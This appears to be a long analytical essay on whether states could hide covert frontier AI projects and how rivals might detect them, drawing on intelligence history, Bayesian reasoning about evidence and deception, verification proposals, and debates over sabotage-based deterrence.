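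China has tried to limit what its researchers can reveal abroad. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information. Soon afterwards, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits make defection and careless talk less likely. But a rival can also infer from them which people the government considers important, much as Flyorov inferred from the missing papers which subject was important to the Americans.

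### Open and closed countries

Open countries can sometimes keep large secrets too. The United States hid the Manhattan Project from Germany even though the project had half a million workers, and the American press mostly censored itself. India hid its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests even though it was a democracy with a lively press.

The American success owed a lot to the war. The project's official history attributed its security largely to patriotism and "loyalty to the fighting men" rather than the threat of punishment. An American government hiding an AI program in peacetime could not count on the same loyalty, especially from researchers who thought the program dangerous. It would also have to deal with competing companies, reporters and courts. The Supermicro indictment, for example, put details of chip shipments on the public record.

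The Soviet government closed ports, stopped the mail and forbade Anadyr's ship crews to go ashore, which an American government could not have done. But officials in such a system may also be slow to correct each other's mistakes. Before Anadyr, one official claimed that the missiles would blend in with Cuba's palm trees. Anastas Mikoyan, a deputy prime minister, thought that the marshal who expected the deployment to stay secret was a fool. Hansen finds no sign that anyone challenged these optimistic views. American secrecy caused a similar problem when compartments kept people from sharing what they knew, but American officials had less to fear from arguing with their superiors.

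China today is also far more open than the Soviet Union was. Its companies publish their models and compete for customers, and some listed banned American chips in permit documents for data centers in the country's west. The government could restrict all this, but its AI industry would lose foreign users and some contact with research elsewhere.

By 1937 Stalin's government had made personal contact with foreign scientists almost impossible, and Soviet nuclear physicists complained that news of Western discoveries reached them late. The isolation also misled many Western officials, who were convinced in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was many years away. Peierls recalled that many Western scientists knew better because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the contacts stopped.

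## How rivals detect deception, and how suspicion misleads them

The Western scientists who had met their Soviet colleagues had a source of information that most officials lacked. Counterdeception, the work of detecting a deception and recovering the truth, usually begins with a second source like this. Analysts compare reports from independent channels and look for incongruities, details that would be unlikely if the accepted story were true.

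### Details that do not fit

In March 1990 a fire seemed to have disabled a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and American intelligence reported it as real. An analyst who had just taken the CIA's course on deception reexamined the evidence and concluded that the Libyans had staged it. Bruce recounts that they had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tires to make smoke and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. The plant was undamaged and still making chemical weapons. Paint and smoke can imitate a fire in a photograph, but any sign of continued production would contradict them.

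The correction was controversial because it showed that earlier reports had been wrong. Bruce sees this as a general problem, because every deception that analysts uncover also exposes a colleague's mistake, which wins them few allies.

The Soviet command bunkers near Chekhov and Sharapovo were harder to recognize, since in a single photograph they could pass for research sites. Air Force analysts needed ten years of images to identify them, and Bruce does not say which changes revealed them. An analyst might, for example, notice trucks removing far more earth than the visible buildings required. The discovery alarmed the Reagan White House because the bunkers implied that Soviet leaders were preparing to direct a long nuclear war.

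Analysts often miss patterns because they receive the evidence in small pieces. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) describes a classified review of American intelligence before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The review found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not examined the accumulated evidence as a whole. A data center disguised as a government archive could similarly escape notice if it added a few cooling towers each year, even though comparing the first and latest images would make the change obvious.

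Contradictory evidence doesn't help an analyst who explains it away. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to expose one of its own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more. Heuer reports that the Germans kept trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

### What the other side knows about the sensors

An analyst also has to ask whether the rival knows how it is being watched, because a rival that understands a sensor can stage what it records. In 1982 and 1983 a team from three American agencies studied what several spies had told Moscow about American satellites. The spies included William Kampiles, who had worked for the CIA, and Geoffrey Prime, who had worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to Bruce, officials concluded that the Soviet Union already understood the usual American methods well. They pressed for new collection programs,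 under tighter secrecy, that Soviet planners would not know to deceive.

A rival that knows about a sensor may still lack the resources to fool it. A dummy data center, for example, would have to give off real heat. Evidence deserves the most weight if the rival doesn't know that anyone is collecting it, or knows but can't practically change it.

### Three explanations for one data center

The Rabta analyst used analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique Heuer developed. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a step-by-step outline, recommends that analysts with different perspectives first list every explanation they can think of. They then compare the explanations with the evidence in a table and ask which evidence best distinguishes between them. The technique aims to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes (Dhami et al., 2019).

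Suppose analysts find a large new data center. They think there is a 90% chance that it is commercial, an 8% chance that it houses a secret military AI project and a 2% chance that it is a decoy meant to draw attention away from a real project elsewhere. The table shows how likely each observation is under each hypothesis, and how the probability of a military project changes as the analysts add the observations one by one. All the numbers are invented.

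| Observation | If commercial | If military AI | If decoy | Probability of military AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large building with its own power line | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Armed guards and no named customers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Cooling fans run day and night | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 41% |
| AI researchers who stopped publishing move nearby | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 87% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, extended to several hypotheses:

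$$P(H_i \mid E_1,\dots,E_k) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E_1 \mid H_i)\cdots P(E_k \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E_1 \mid H_j)\cdots P(E_k \mid H_j)}.$$

The building and its power line are the most conspicuous evidence, but they don't help distinguish the three hypotheses, which all predict them equally well. The guards count against commercial use, and the fans count against a decoy. The researchers' move would be surprising under any of the hypotheses, but it still points to a military project because it is ten times as likely if the project is military.

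The result therefore depends heavily on the report about the researchers. Suppose it comes from one informant, and there is a 20% chance that he would tell this story whether or not it was true. The probability of hearing it from him is then

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36$$

if the project is military, and $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.216$ if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 1.7, and the final probability from 87% to 54%. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) similarly list the ability to handle unreliable sources among the factors that affect how well a formal model resists deception.

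The table can also mislead by leaving out an explanation. A government records center, for example, would have guards and busy fans too. If the analysts had given that explanation a 10% chance and commercial use 80%, the first three observations would have left the military hypothesis at 28% instead of 41%.

### Angleton and the Soviet master plan

James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974. As a young officer in wartime London, he had access to decrypted German messages and knew about Fortitude and the double agents. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, thinks the success of those operations was one reason Angleton later believed that the Soviet Union was running a "strategic deception" of its own.

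Robarge thinks Angleton was a useful voice of caution until the early 1960s, in an agency eager for information about the Soviet Union. Western services were losing agents and finding spies in their ranks. But he then spent about ten years hunting for a Soviet agent inside the CIA, relying on a single KGB defector, Anatoli Golitsyn, whose allegations grew steadily more fantastic. Angleton had no other source to check them against.

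Angleton also kept treating the split between China and the Soviet Union as disinformation long after others had discredited the idea. He withheld some usable intelligence because he thought it might be planted, and he largely ignored the East German, Czech, Chinese and Cuban services. The search for the one Soviet agent known to have penetrated the CIA in Angleton's time did more harm than the agent did. But Robarge warns that some popular stories about Angleton are exaggerated or unprovable, including the claim that he shut down operations against the Soviet Union for years.

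Angleton's mistakes made the next generation reluctant to look for deception. When the Reagan administration asked for more work on deception, Bruce recalls, many CIA operations officers regarded it as an imaginary threat and felt that the search for it had already done them enough damage. At a 1984 conference, held while the Soviet Union was hiding its biological weapons program, Biopreparat, he sorted about 75 officials into "believers," "non-believers" and "agnostics," and few if any changed their minds.

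Heuer suggests that people suspect deception too often because they judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, and successful deceptions are memorable. Historians write about Fortitude but seldom about operations that involved no deception. Bruce's figures could also lead readers to overestimate how common deception is. He studied eight major intelligence failures, from Pearl Harbor to Iraq, and found that denial contributed to all eight and deception to six. Because he chose the cases for being failures, they can't show how often a puzzling report results from deception.

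### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and was producing chemical ones. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear program since 1991. A presidential commission published its explanation for the error in 2005.

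After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was far larger than any of them had estimated, so the WMD Commission's *Case Study* treats their suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons again as reasonable. But over time this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption," and analysts began to require proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and the commission concluded that they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved."

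Satellite images from 2001 contradicted an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had described mobile biological weapons plants. Analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception, but Curveball had made up his story. His reports also influenced the chemical weapons analysts, who had been starting to think that Iraq had little. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

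Analysts also misread an increase in their own evidence. Starting in March 2002, they saw more trucks of a type they associated with chemical weapons. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how large the increase was. The extra sightings may have come partly from the extra pictures. Similarly, someone who didn't know that Epoch AI had widened its search for data centers could easily mistake the new entries in its database for a construction boom.

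The State and Energy Departments dissented from parts of the 2002 assessment and came somewhat closer to the truth. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. It also doubted that better analysis would have reached the right answer, because only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop work. The analysts were right that Saddam was hiding something, but much of it was weakness. He wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted to look strong, so he kept obstructing inspectors after the stockpiles were gone.

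### When no evidence can count against a theory

The error over Iraq is easier to see in terms of odds. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a state has a hidden program, $\bar{H}$ the hypothesis that it does not, and $E$ the event that a search finds something. A search either finds something or doesn't, so under each hypothesis the two probabilities add up to 1. It follows that

$$\text{if} \quad \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \bar{H})} > 1, \quad \text{then} \quad \frac{P(\bar{E} \mid H)}{P(\bar{E} \mid \bar{H})} < 1.$$

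If finding signs of a hidden program would make it more likely that one exists, then searching and finding nothing must make it less likely. An analyst who counts both results as evidence for a program has made a mistake about probability.

If an analyst is 80% sure that a hidden program exists, the odds are 4 to 1. If each independent search would find an existing program 30% of the time, each empty search multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio of 0.7. Ten empty searches lower the odds to about 0.11 to 1, a probability of about 10%.

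The analyst might object that the program could be too well hidden for any search to find. That is a separate hypothesis, and it needs its own share of the initial 80%:

| Hypothesis | Before searching | After ten empty searches |
|---|---|---|
| Program with ordinary concealment | 70% | 6% |
| Program with perfect concealment | 10% | 31% |
| No program | 20% | 63% |

The evidence has almost ruled out an ordinary program, so most of the remaining suspicion is of a perfectly hidden one. Only a different kind of evidence could change the odds of 2 to 1 between no program and a perfectly hidden one, because further searches would find nothing in either case. CIA analysts told the WMD Commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Their position was coherent, but it meant they were unlikely to receive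 any evidence that could correct them.

An American analyst who suspects China of concealing a lead in AI could make the same mistake. If the analyst treats a strong Chinese model as evidence of a secret lead, they have to treat a weak one as evidence against it, not as proof of how much China is holding back. The analyst could avoid the error by writing down, before the next release, how good they would expect the model to be if China were hiding a lead and how good if it were not.

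### Proposals for finding secret AI projects

Several proposals list ways to find covert AI projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a ban on certain AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar mix of mechanisms for locating chips. Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Both assume an agreement that doesn't exist, though some of the mechanisms could work without one.

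| Mechanism | What it could reveal | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Existence, size, capability, speed or purpose, depending on the person | Nobody's, though the person may have to leave the country |
| Interviews | The same, if people answer truthfully | The monitored state's, for people inside its borders |
| Financial tracking | Chip rentals and hiring, and so existence and rough size | Nobody's for stolen or intercepted records; otherwise that of whoever holds them |
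| Supply-chain records | How many chips a project could have | The supplier countries', or the state's own if it makes the chips |
| Inspections | Existence and size at a chosen site, and sometimes its use | The monitored state's |

The methods a rival can use without the monitored state's consent mostly reveal a project's existence and size. To learn the project's purpose or what its systems can do, the rival needs access to people or machines, which the state can usually refuse. Whistleblowers are the main exception. Scher suggests paying them, citing a US program that gives people who report securities fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers' families, which would matter more to someone in Pasechnik's position.

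Interviews are feasible because only tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, by Scher's estimate. But screening even a group that small produces false alarms. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, mentions an AI lie detector that was 98% accurate in a laboratory and would doubtless do worse in the field. If it stayed 98% accurate on 10,000 researchers, 100 of whom were lying about a secret project, it would flag 98 of the liars and 198 honest researchers.

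*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. Scher and Abecassis propose banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Some research would still go undetected. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small, although testing whether a method works at full scale takes far more chips.

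A state's refusal of an inspection is evidence of guilt, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether the rules allow refusals. Suppose that 95% of guilty states would refuse, and that without a treaty half of innocent ones would too, to protect military or commercial secrets. A refusal is then only 1.9 times as likely from a guilty state as from an innocent one. Under a treaty that allowed no refusals, perhaps 5% of innocent states would still refuse, and a refusal would be 19 times as likely from a guilty state. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members the right to demand short-notice inspections that the inspected state may not refuse, though Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

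### Whether AI helps the observer or the deceiver

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask whether AI will make secret nuclear weapons programs harder to detect. They subtract a score for detection, $D$, from a score for the ability to evade it, $P$:

$$\text{RAI}(t) = P(t) - D(t).$$

The model's creators start with $P = 20$ and $D = 50$ because most experts think detection is ahead today. They chose these scores themselves and present the model as an aid to reasoning, not a forecast. In the model, evasion improves steadily as companies develop better general-purpose AI, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear program in 1991.

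This asymmetry is probably weaker for AI projects. Private researchers already monitor data centers with commercial satellite images, without waiting for a crisis or a treaty. AI also helps with the shortage of analysts that Jeremiah found in 1998. An automated system could check each of China's more than 1,000 data centers with the same kind of ten-year comparison that exposed the Soviet bunkers.

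It would also find many more things that look suspicious. Suppose that a system checks 1,000 innocent sites for 20 independent warning signs, and that each sign appears by chance at 1% of them. The share of sites with at least one warning is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%,$$

or about 180 sites. An agency that already believed in a hidden program could find something at any of them to support its view.

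AI helps the deceiver more with documents, messages and informants. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, points out that language models can give a fraudulent source a consistent life story, an endless supply of plausible secrets, and fake photographs and documents. Large rewards for whistleblowers would attract fraudulent sources, and with AI they could be much more convincing than Curveball was. Mulligan also imagines a country that generates ten fake telephone calls for every genuine one of intelligence value.

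Mulligan concludes that human sources will become more valuable, because an agent inside the organization might know which calls took place. Jones's lemma applies here too, since the agent would be a channel the deceiver doesn't control. But Mulligan also expects cameras, facial recognition and automated analysis of people's movements to make it harder for intelligence officers to meet their agents, so rivals may have fewer human sources even as the need for them grows.

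AI analysis seems to favor the observer when the evidence is physical, such as buildings, heat and chip shipments, and the deceiver when it consists of words and recordings. Rivals should therefore get better at detecting large AI projects and estimating their size, but may find it harder to learn what the systems can do and what they are for. Even a stolen model might be an inferior version that the deceiver let them steal.

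## How long concealment would last and what it would gain

A covert AI project only has to stay secret until its rivals can no longer do much about it. Khrushchev planned to announce his missiles in Cuba in November 1962, but the United States discovered them in mid-October and he had to withdraw them. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, worked behind its cover for about 16 years. How long an AI project would need to stay hidden depends on how fast it could work in secret.

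### The chance of staying hidden

In the simplest model, the rival has the same chance $p$ of discovering the project every month. The chance that the project stays hidden for $T$ months is then

$$S = (1-p)^T.$$

A project that needs 24 months has a 48% chance of finishing in secret if $p$ is 3%, but only an 8% chance if $p$ is 10%.

Nobody has measured $p$ for an AI project, but the leak rates of earlier secret programs give a very rough idea. For a project with 1,000 insiders, the Los Alamos rate would be about 3.3% a month and the Biopreparat rate about 0.1%. A rival would also have satellites, sales records and intercepted messages, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that public information reveals little about what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods. It judges that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could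 be fully confident that no hidden site of that size exists.

*How to Catch a GPU* also gives a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden site. Outsiders have not traced 4.5 million AI chips to an owner, but the paper estimates that they could trace all but about a million. That is similar in scale to Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China. The ceiling does not show how long a smaller project would stay hidden.

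The monthly risk would also change over time. It would probably be high during construction, when the project is buying chips and hiring, and lower once the building looks like its neighbors. It would rise again if a rival became alarmed and assigned more analysts. The months are also not independent, because evidence accumulates. The analysts who identified the Soviet command bunkers needed ten years of images.

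A different kind of dependence helps the deceiver. Suppose a government thinks its cover story is equally likely to be good, with a 1% risk of exposure each month, or bad, with a 10% risk. The average risk is 5.5%, and a project that faced that risk every month would have a 26% chance of staying hidden for two years. The government's actual chance is 43%, because a good cover story would last that long 79% of the time. If the project is still hidden after one year, the probability that the cover story is good rises from 50% to 76%. A rival should therefore expect the projects it has not yet found to be harder to find than those it has found.

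### What hiding costs in time

A project that hides its hardware will usually have less of it, and so will take longer. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that, during the period when AI systems do much of the research on their successors, a project with a tenth of the research compute would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

Research compute here means the chips used for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The model cuts all three by the same proportion, then keeps the total fixed and compares how long the larger and smaller projects take to get from one level of capability to another. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the model assumes that a tenth of the experiments yields more than a tenth of the research progress. But the smaller project also has to make up for its missing chips with better software, and each further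 software improvement is harder to find.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. Another important input, how much additional experiments speed up that progress, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The model also treats AI development as one continuous training run, but real developers sometimes restart from scratch. Restarting would hurt a small project more, so the true slowdown may be larger.

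Together, this estimate and the survival formula show how much the delay matters. Suppose an open project would need four months to reach some capability, and a covert one has a tenth as much compute.

| Slowdown | Months the project must hide | Chance of success at 3% a month | Chance of success at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 14 | 65% | 23% |
| 6 times | 24 | 48% | 8% |
| 8 times | 32 | 38% | 3% |

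A state could try to lower the monthly risk of discovery by making the project smaller, but the project would then take longer, which can raise the total risk. If a project with a tenth of the compute takes six times as long, it is more likely to stay secret only if its monthly risk is less than about a sixth of the full-size project's. For example, a full-size project with a 10% monthly risk has a 66% chance of staying hidden for its four months, while a project a tenth of the size with a 3% monthly risk has a 48% chance of staying hidden for its 24 months. The smaller project would do better only if its monthly risk fell below about 1.7%.

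Faster AI progress would reduce the time a project has to stay secret. If an open project could make an advance in one month instead of four, a covert one would need six months instead of 24. At a 10% monthly risk of discovery, its chance of finishing undetected would rise from 8% to 53%. The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining measure in 2026 suggests that changes of this size are possible, although that measure covers only one stage of training.

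However, an unrestrained open rival would make 24 months' worth of progress in the 24 months that the covert project spent making four months' worth. Hiding hardware therefore makes most sense for a state that wants one particular capability, or whose rivals have agreed to slow down.

Rivals do slow down in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which allows legal compute to grow but tightly limits new algorithms. The group reasons that algorithms, unlike compute, can spread to a covert project. One reader asked what would stop the covert project from reinventing the forbidden algorithms. The slowdown estimate is a partial answer, since reinventing them would take experiments and the project would have few chips to run them on.

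The delay is much smaller if the state hides only what a known data center is doing. In the earlier example, a third of the machines at a climate center were secretly training a model to break into networks. If the sixfold estimate scales smoothly to smaller cuts, a project with a third of the chips would be about 2.4 times slower than one with all of them. The center could also keep buying new chips openly, unlike a hidden site.

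### When secrecy helps research

Hiding a project may also change how well its researchers work. Most scholars of innovation think openness helps, because people who share ideas can combine them and compete to improve them. But secretive American agencies have produced radical inventions, including the reconnaissance satellites that ended the missile gap. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) ask whether such agencies succeed because of their secrecy or in spite of it.

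They distinguish external secrecy, which keeps information from foreigners, from internal secrecy, which keeps it from colleagues and superiors. An agency often needs internal secrecy to maintain external secrecy, because anyone who knows a secret might be a spy or a leaker. In their model, a researcher has a risky idea and needs a manager's approval to use it. A pilot study could show whether the idea works, but running the study and using the result both have political downsides. The manager also has to approve the study in an open agency, but in a secret one the researcher can run it without telling him.

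In a simplified version, let $V$ be the value of an idea that passes its pilot study, $\lambda$ the chance that it passes, $k$ the cost of authorizing the study and $c$ the cost of authorizing its use. Someone who did not authorize its use bears only a share $x$ of $c$. The manager will approve an open study, and the researcher will run a secret one, if respectively

$$\lambda(V-c) > k \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda(V-xc) > k.$$

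With $V = 10$, $c = 4$, $k = 2$, $x = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the left-hand sides are 1.8 and 2.7. The manager would refuse the study, but the researcher would run it secretly, even though they value the idea equally and face the same costs. She knows that the manager will take most of the blame for using the idea if it works. He prefers not to ask what she is doing, because he would have to stop her if he knew.

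Joseph and Poznansky conclude that secret research should produce more rejected ideas than open research, but also more radical successes. Their two main cases are Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt at mind control. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't show how often secrecy helps.

A covert AI project would gain little in this way if it were only training a larger version of an existing system, since no official would be embarrassed to approve that. Secrecy might help with an idea that looked reckless, such as letting an AI system redesign itself without supervision. But the model describes government agencies, and private AI companies already reward risky ideas. For them, the main effect of secrecy would probably be to keep researchers from learning from each other, as it did in the Soviet atomic bomb project.

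### Discovery without a response

Weimar Germany got away with breaking the Treaty of Versailles even though Allied inspectors saw through its explanations. Godson and Wirtz add that the German government had not organized every violation. Some people hid weapons or factory equipment on their own initiative, for profit, so a hidden store of rifles did not prove that Germany was rearming. Similarly, an American official who learned of a warehouse full of smuggled chips in China would not know from that alone whether the Chinese government was responsible.

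In 2000, Godson and Wirtz saw Iraq repeating the German experience. They wrote that hardly anyone believed Iraq had complied with its obligation to disarm, but that its plausible if unlikely explanations had worn down other governments' interest in pursuing the matter. They expected treaties with many members to be especially vulnerable to this, because governments would not abandon a whole agreement over suspicions about one state. In 2003 the United States acted on its suspicions and invaded Iraq, which turned out not to have the weapons. A government that hesitates to act on unclear evidence may therefore be right to do so, though it may also be avoiding an unpleasant duty.

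A slow response by rivals after discovery helps the project in the same way as a longer secret. If rivals need $d$ months to agree on what they have found and stop the project, it has to stay hidden for only $T-d$ months. A six-month delay raises the 24-month project's chance of success from 48% to 58% if the monthly risk of discovery is 3%, and from 8% to 15% if the risk is 10%.

The timing of discovery matters more for AI than it did for German rearmament. Even after Germany's squadrons were flying, the Allies could still have demanded that Germany dismantle them. A finished AI model is easy to copy and store elsewhere, so destroying the data center that trained it would not destroy the model, although its owner would still need chips to run it.

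### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that governments will not hesitate in this way over AI. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could dominate all others. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to achieving this, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and finally with military strikes on data centers. They expect this threat to deter every state from trying, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

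The name recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, but under MAIM a state threatens to attack before its rival succeeds, rather than to retaliate after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

States can sabotage only what they have found, however, and AI Frontiers argues that observation is the scheme's weak point. AI progress is hard to judge by counting chips, and a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report. The work is also spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States that develop frontier models. Spying can itself provoke a conflict, because an agent who can monitor a rival's work can also steal it. A government that suspected a breakthrough would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once.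 Its rival would face the same choice, so each would have a reason to strike first.

Other critics doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states will act, but argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could prevent progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would slow AI development rather than stop it permanently, and that AI-driven surveillance might make covert sabotage infeasible. If frontier projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten only military strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

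Analysts at the research organization RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up its program in response to a threat loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. If so, a threatened state has little to lose by continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because it would push the state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection.

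MAIM's defenders answer the observability objection by saying that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without deterrence. This is true and a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it does not explain how a threat could stop a project that nobody has noticed.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, in most projections, fully automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals plenty of time to intervene. How much of that time rivals could use depends on how soon they notice. At a 10% monthly risk of discovery, a project would have a 53% chance of staying hidden for six months and a 28% chance of staying hidden for a year. The AI Futures Project's estimate strengthens their argument when the hardware is hidden, because a project small enough to hide would also be slow, but not when a state secretly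 starts automated research in a data center that rivals already know about.

Hendrycks and Khoja are least convincing on red lines. They argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested them by taking down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while a government could start automated AI research in a closed laboratory without its rivals knowing that it had crossed any line, vague or precise.

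Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will eventually inspect each other's chips and data centers, and that the threat of sabotage will give them a reason to agree. The threat might do so, but a state that expected to win in secret would have a reason to refuse inspections.

### When suspicion is enough

Concealment can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in new military power and a rival that can attack to stop it. The investment takes time to have an effect, which gives the rival a window for a preventive war, as the political scientist David Lake explains in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva. If the rival can observe the decision to invest with certainty, the threat of war deters the state, and there is peace. If the rival cannot see the decision, the state may be tempted to invest in secret and reveal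 the new power only once it is in place. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

The survival formula can illustrate both halves of the argument. Suppose that a covert AI project costs a state 1, and that the state gains 10 if it finishes undiscovered but loses another 5 if its rival finds the project and attacks. The project is worth starting if

$$10S - 5(1-S) - 1 > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad S > 0.4.$$

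A 24-month project is therefore tempting at a monthly risk of 3%, where $S$ is 48%, but not at 10%, where it is 8%.

Now take the rival's side. It thinks there is an even chance that the state began such a project two years ago, and it has found nothing since. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a project exists is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.48}{0.5 \times 0.48 + 0.5} \approx 32\%$$

if its monthly chance of finding one was 3%, and about 7% if the chance was 10%. In the earlier example of sabotage, attacking was worthwhile above 20%. A rival with poor intelligence would therefore attack after two years of finding nothing. It would not be making the analysts' mistake over Iraq, because it has correctly counted the lack of evidence against the project. The evidence was simply too weak to reassure it, and about two-thirds of such attacks would hit a state that had no project.

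Concealment works much better against a rival that has little suspicion to begin with. If the rival had started with a 5% suspicion, two years of finding nothing at the 3% rate would have reduced it to about 2.5%, far below the threshold. India had this advantage in 1998, when American officials assumed that its new government would not test nuclear weapons.

The threshold depends on the stakes. Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the invasion of Iraq. In their summary on Duck of Minerva, they emphasize that after the September 11, 2001, attacks, American doctrine treated unlikely but catastrophic threats as certain. The United States was far stronger than Iraq and demanded incontrovertible proof of disarmament, which it could not get.

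Governments that came to see superintelligence as a threat to their existence might reason in the same way. If the rival valued stopping a real project at 100 instead of 10, and still put the downside of sabotage at 2, the threshold would fall from 20% to 2%. Even the rival whose suspicion had fallen to 2.5% would then attack. A state with nothing to hide could protect itself by making a hidden project easier to find. If it admitted enough inspectors to raise the rival's monthly chance of discovering such a project to 10%, two years without a finding would reduce a 5% suspicion to about 0.4%.
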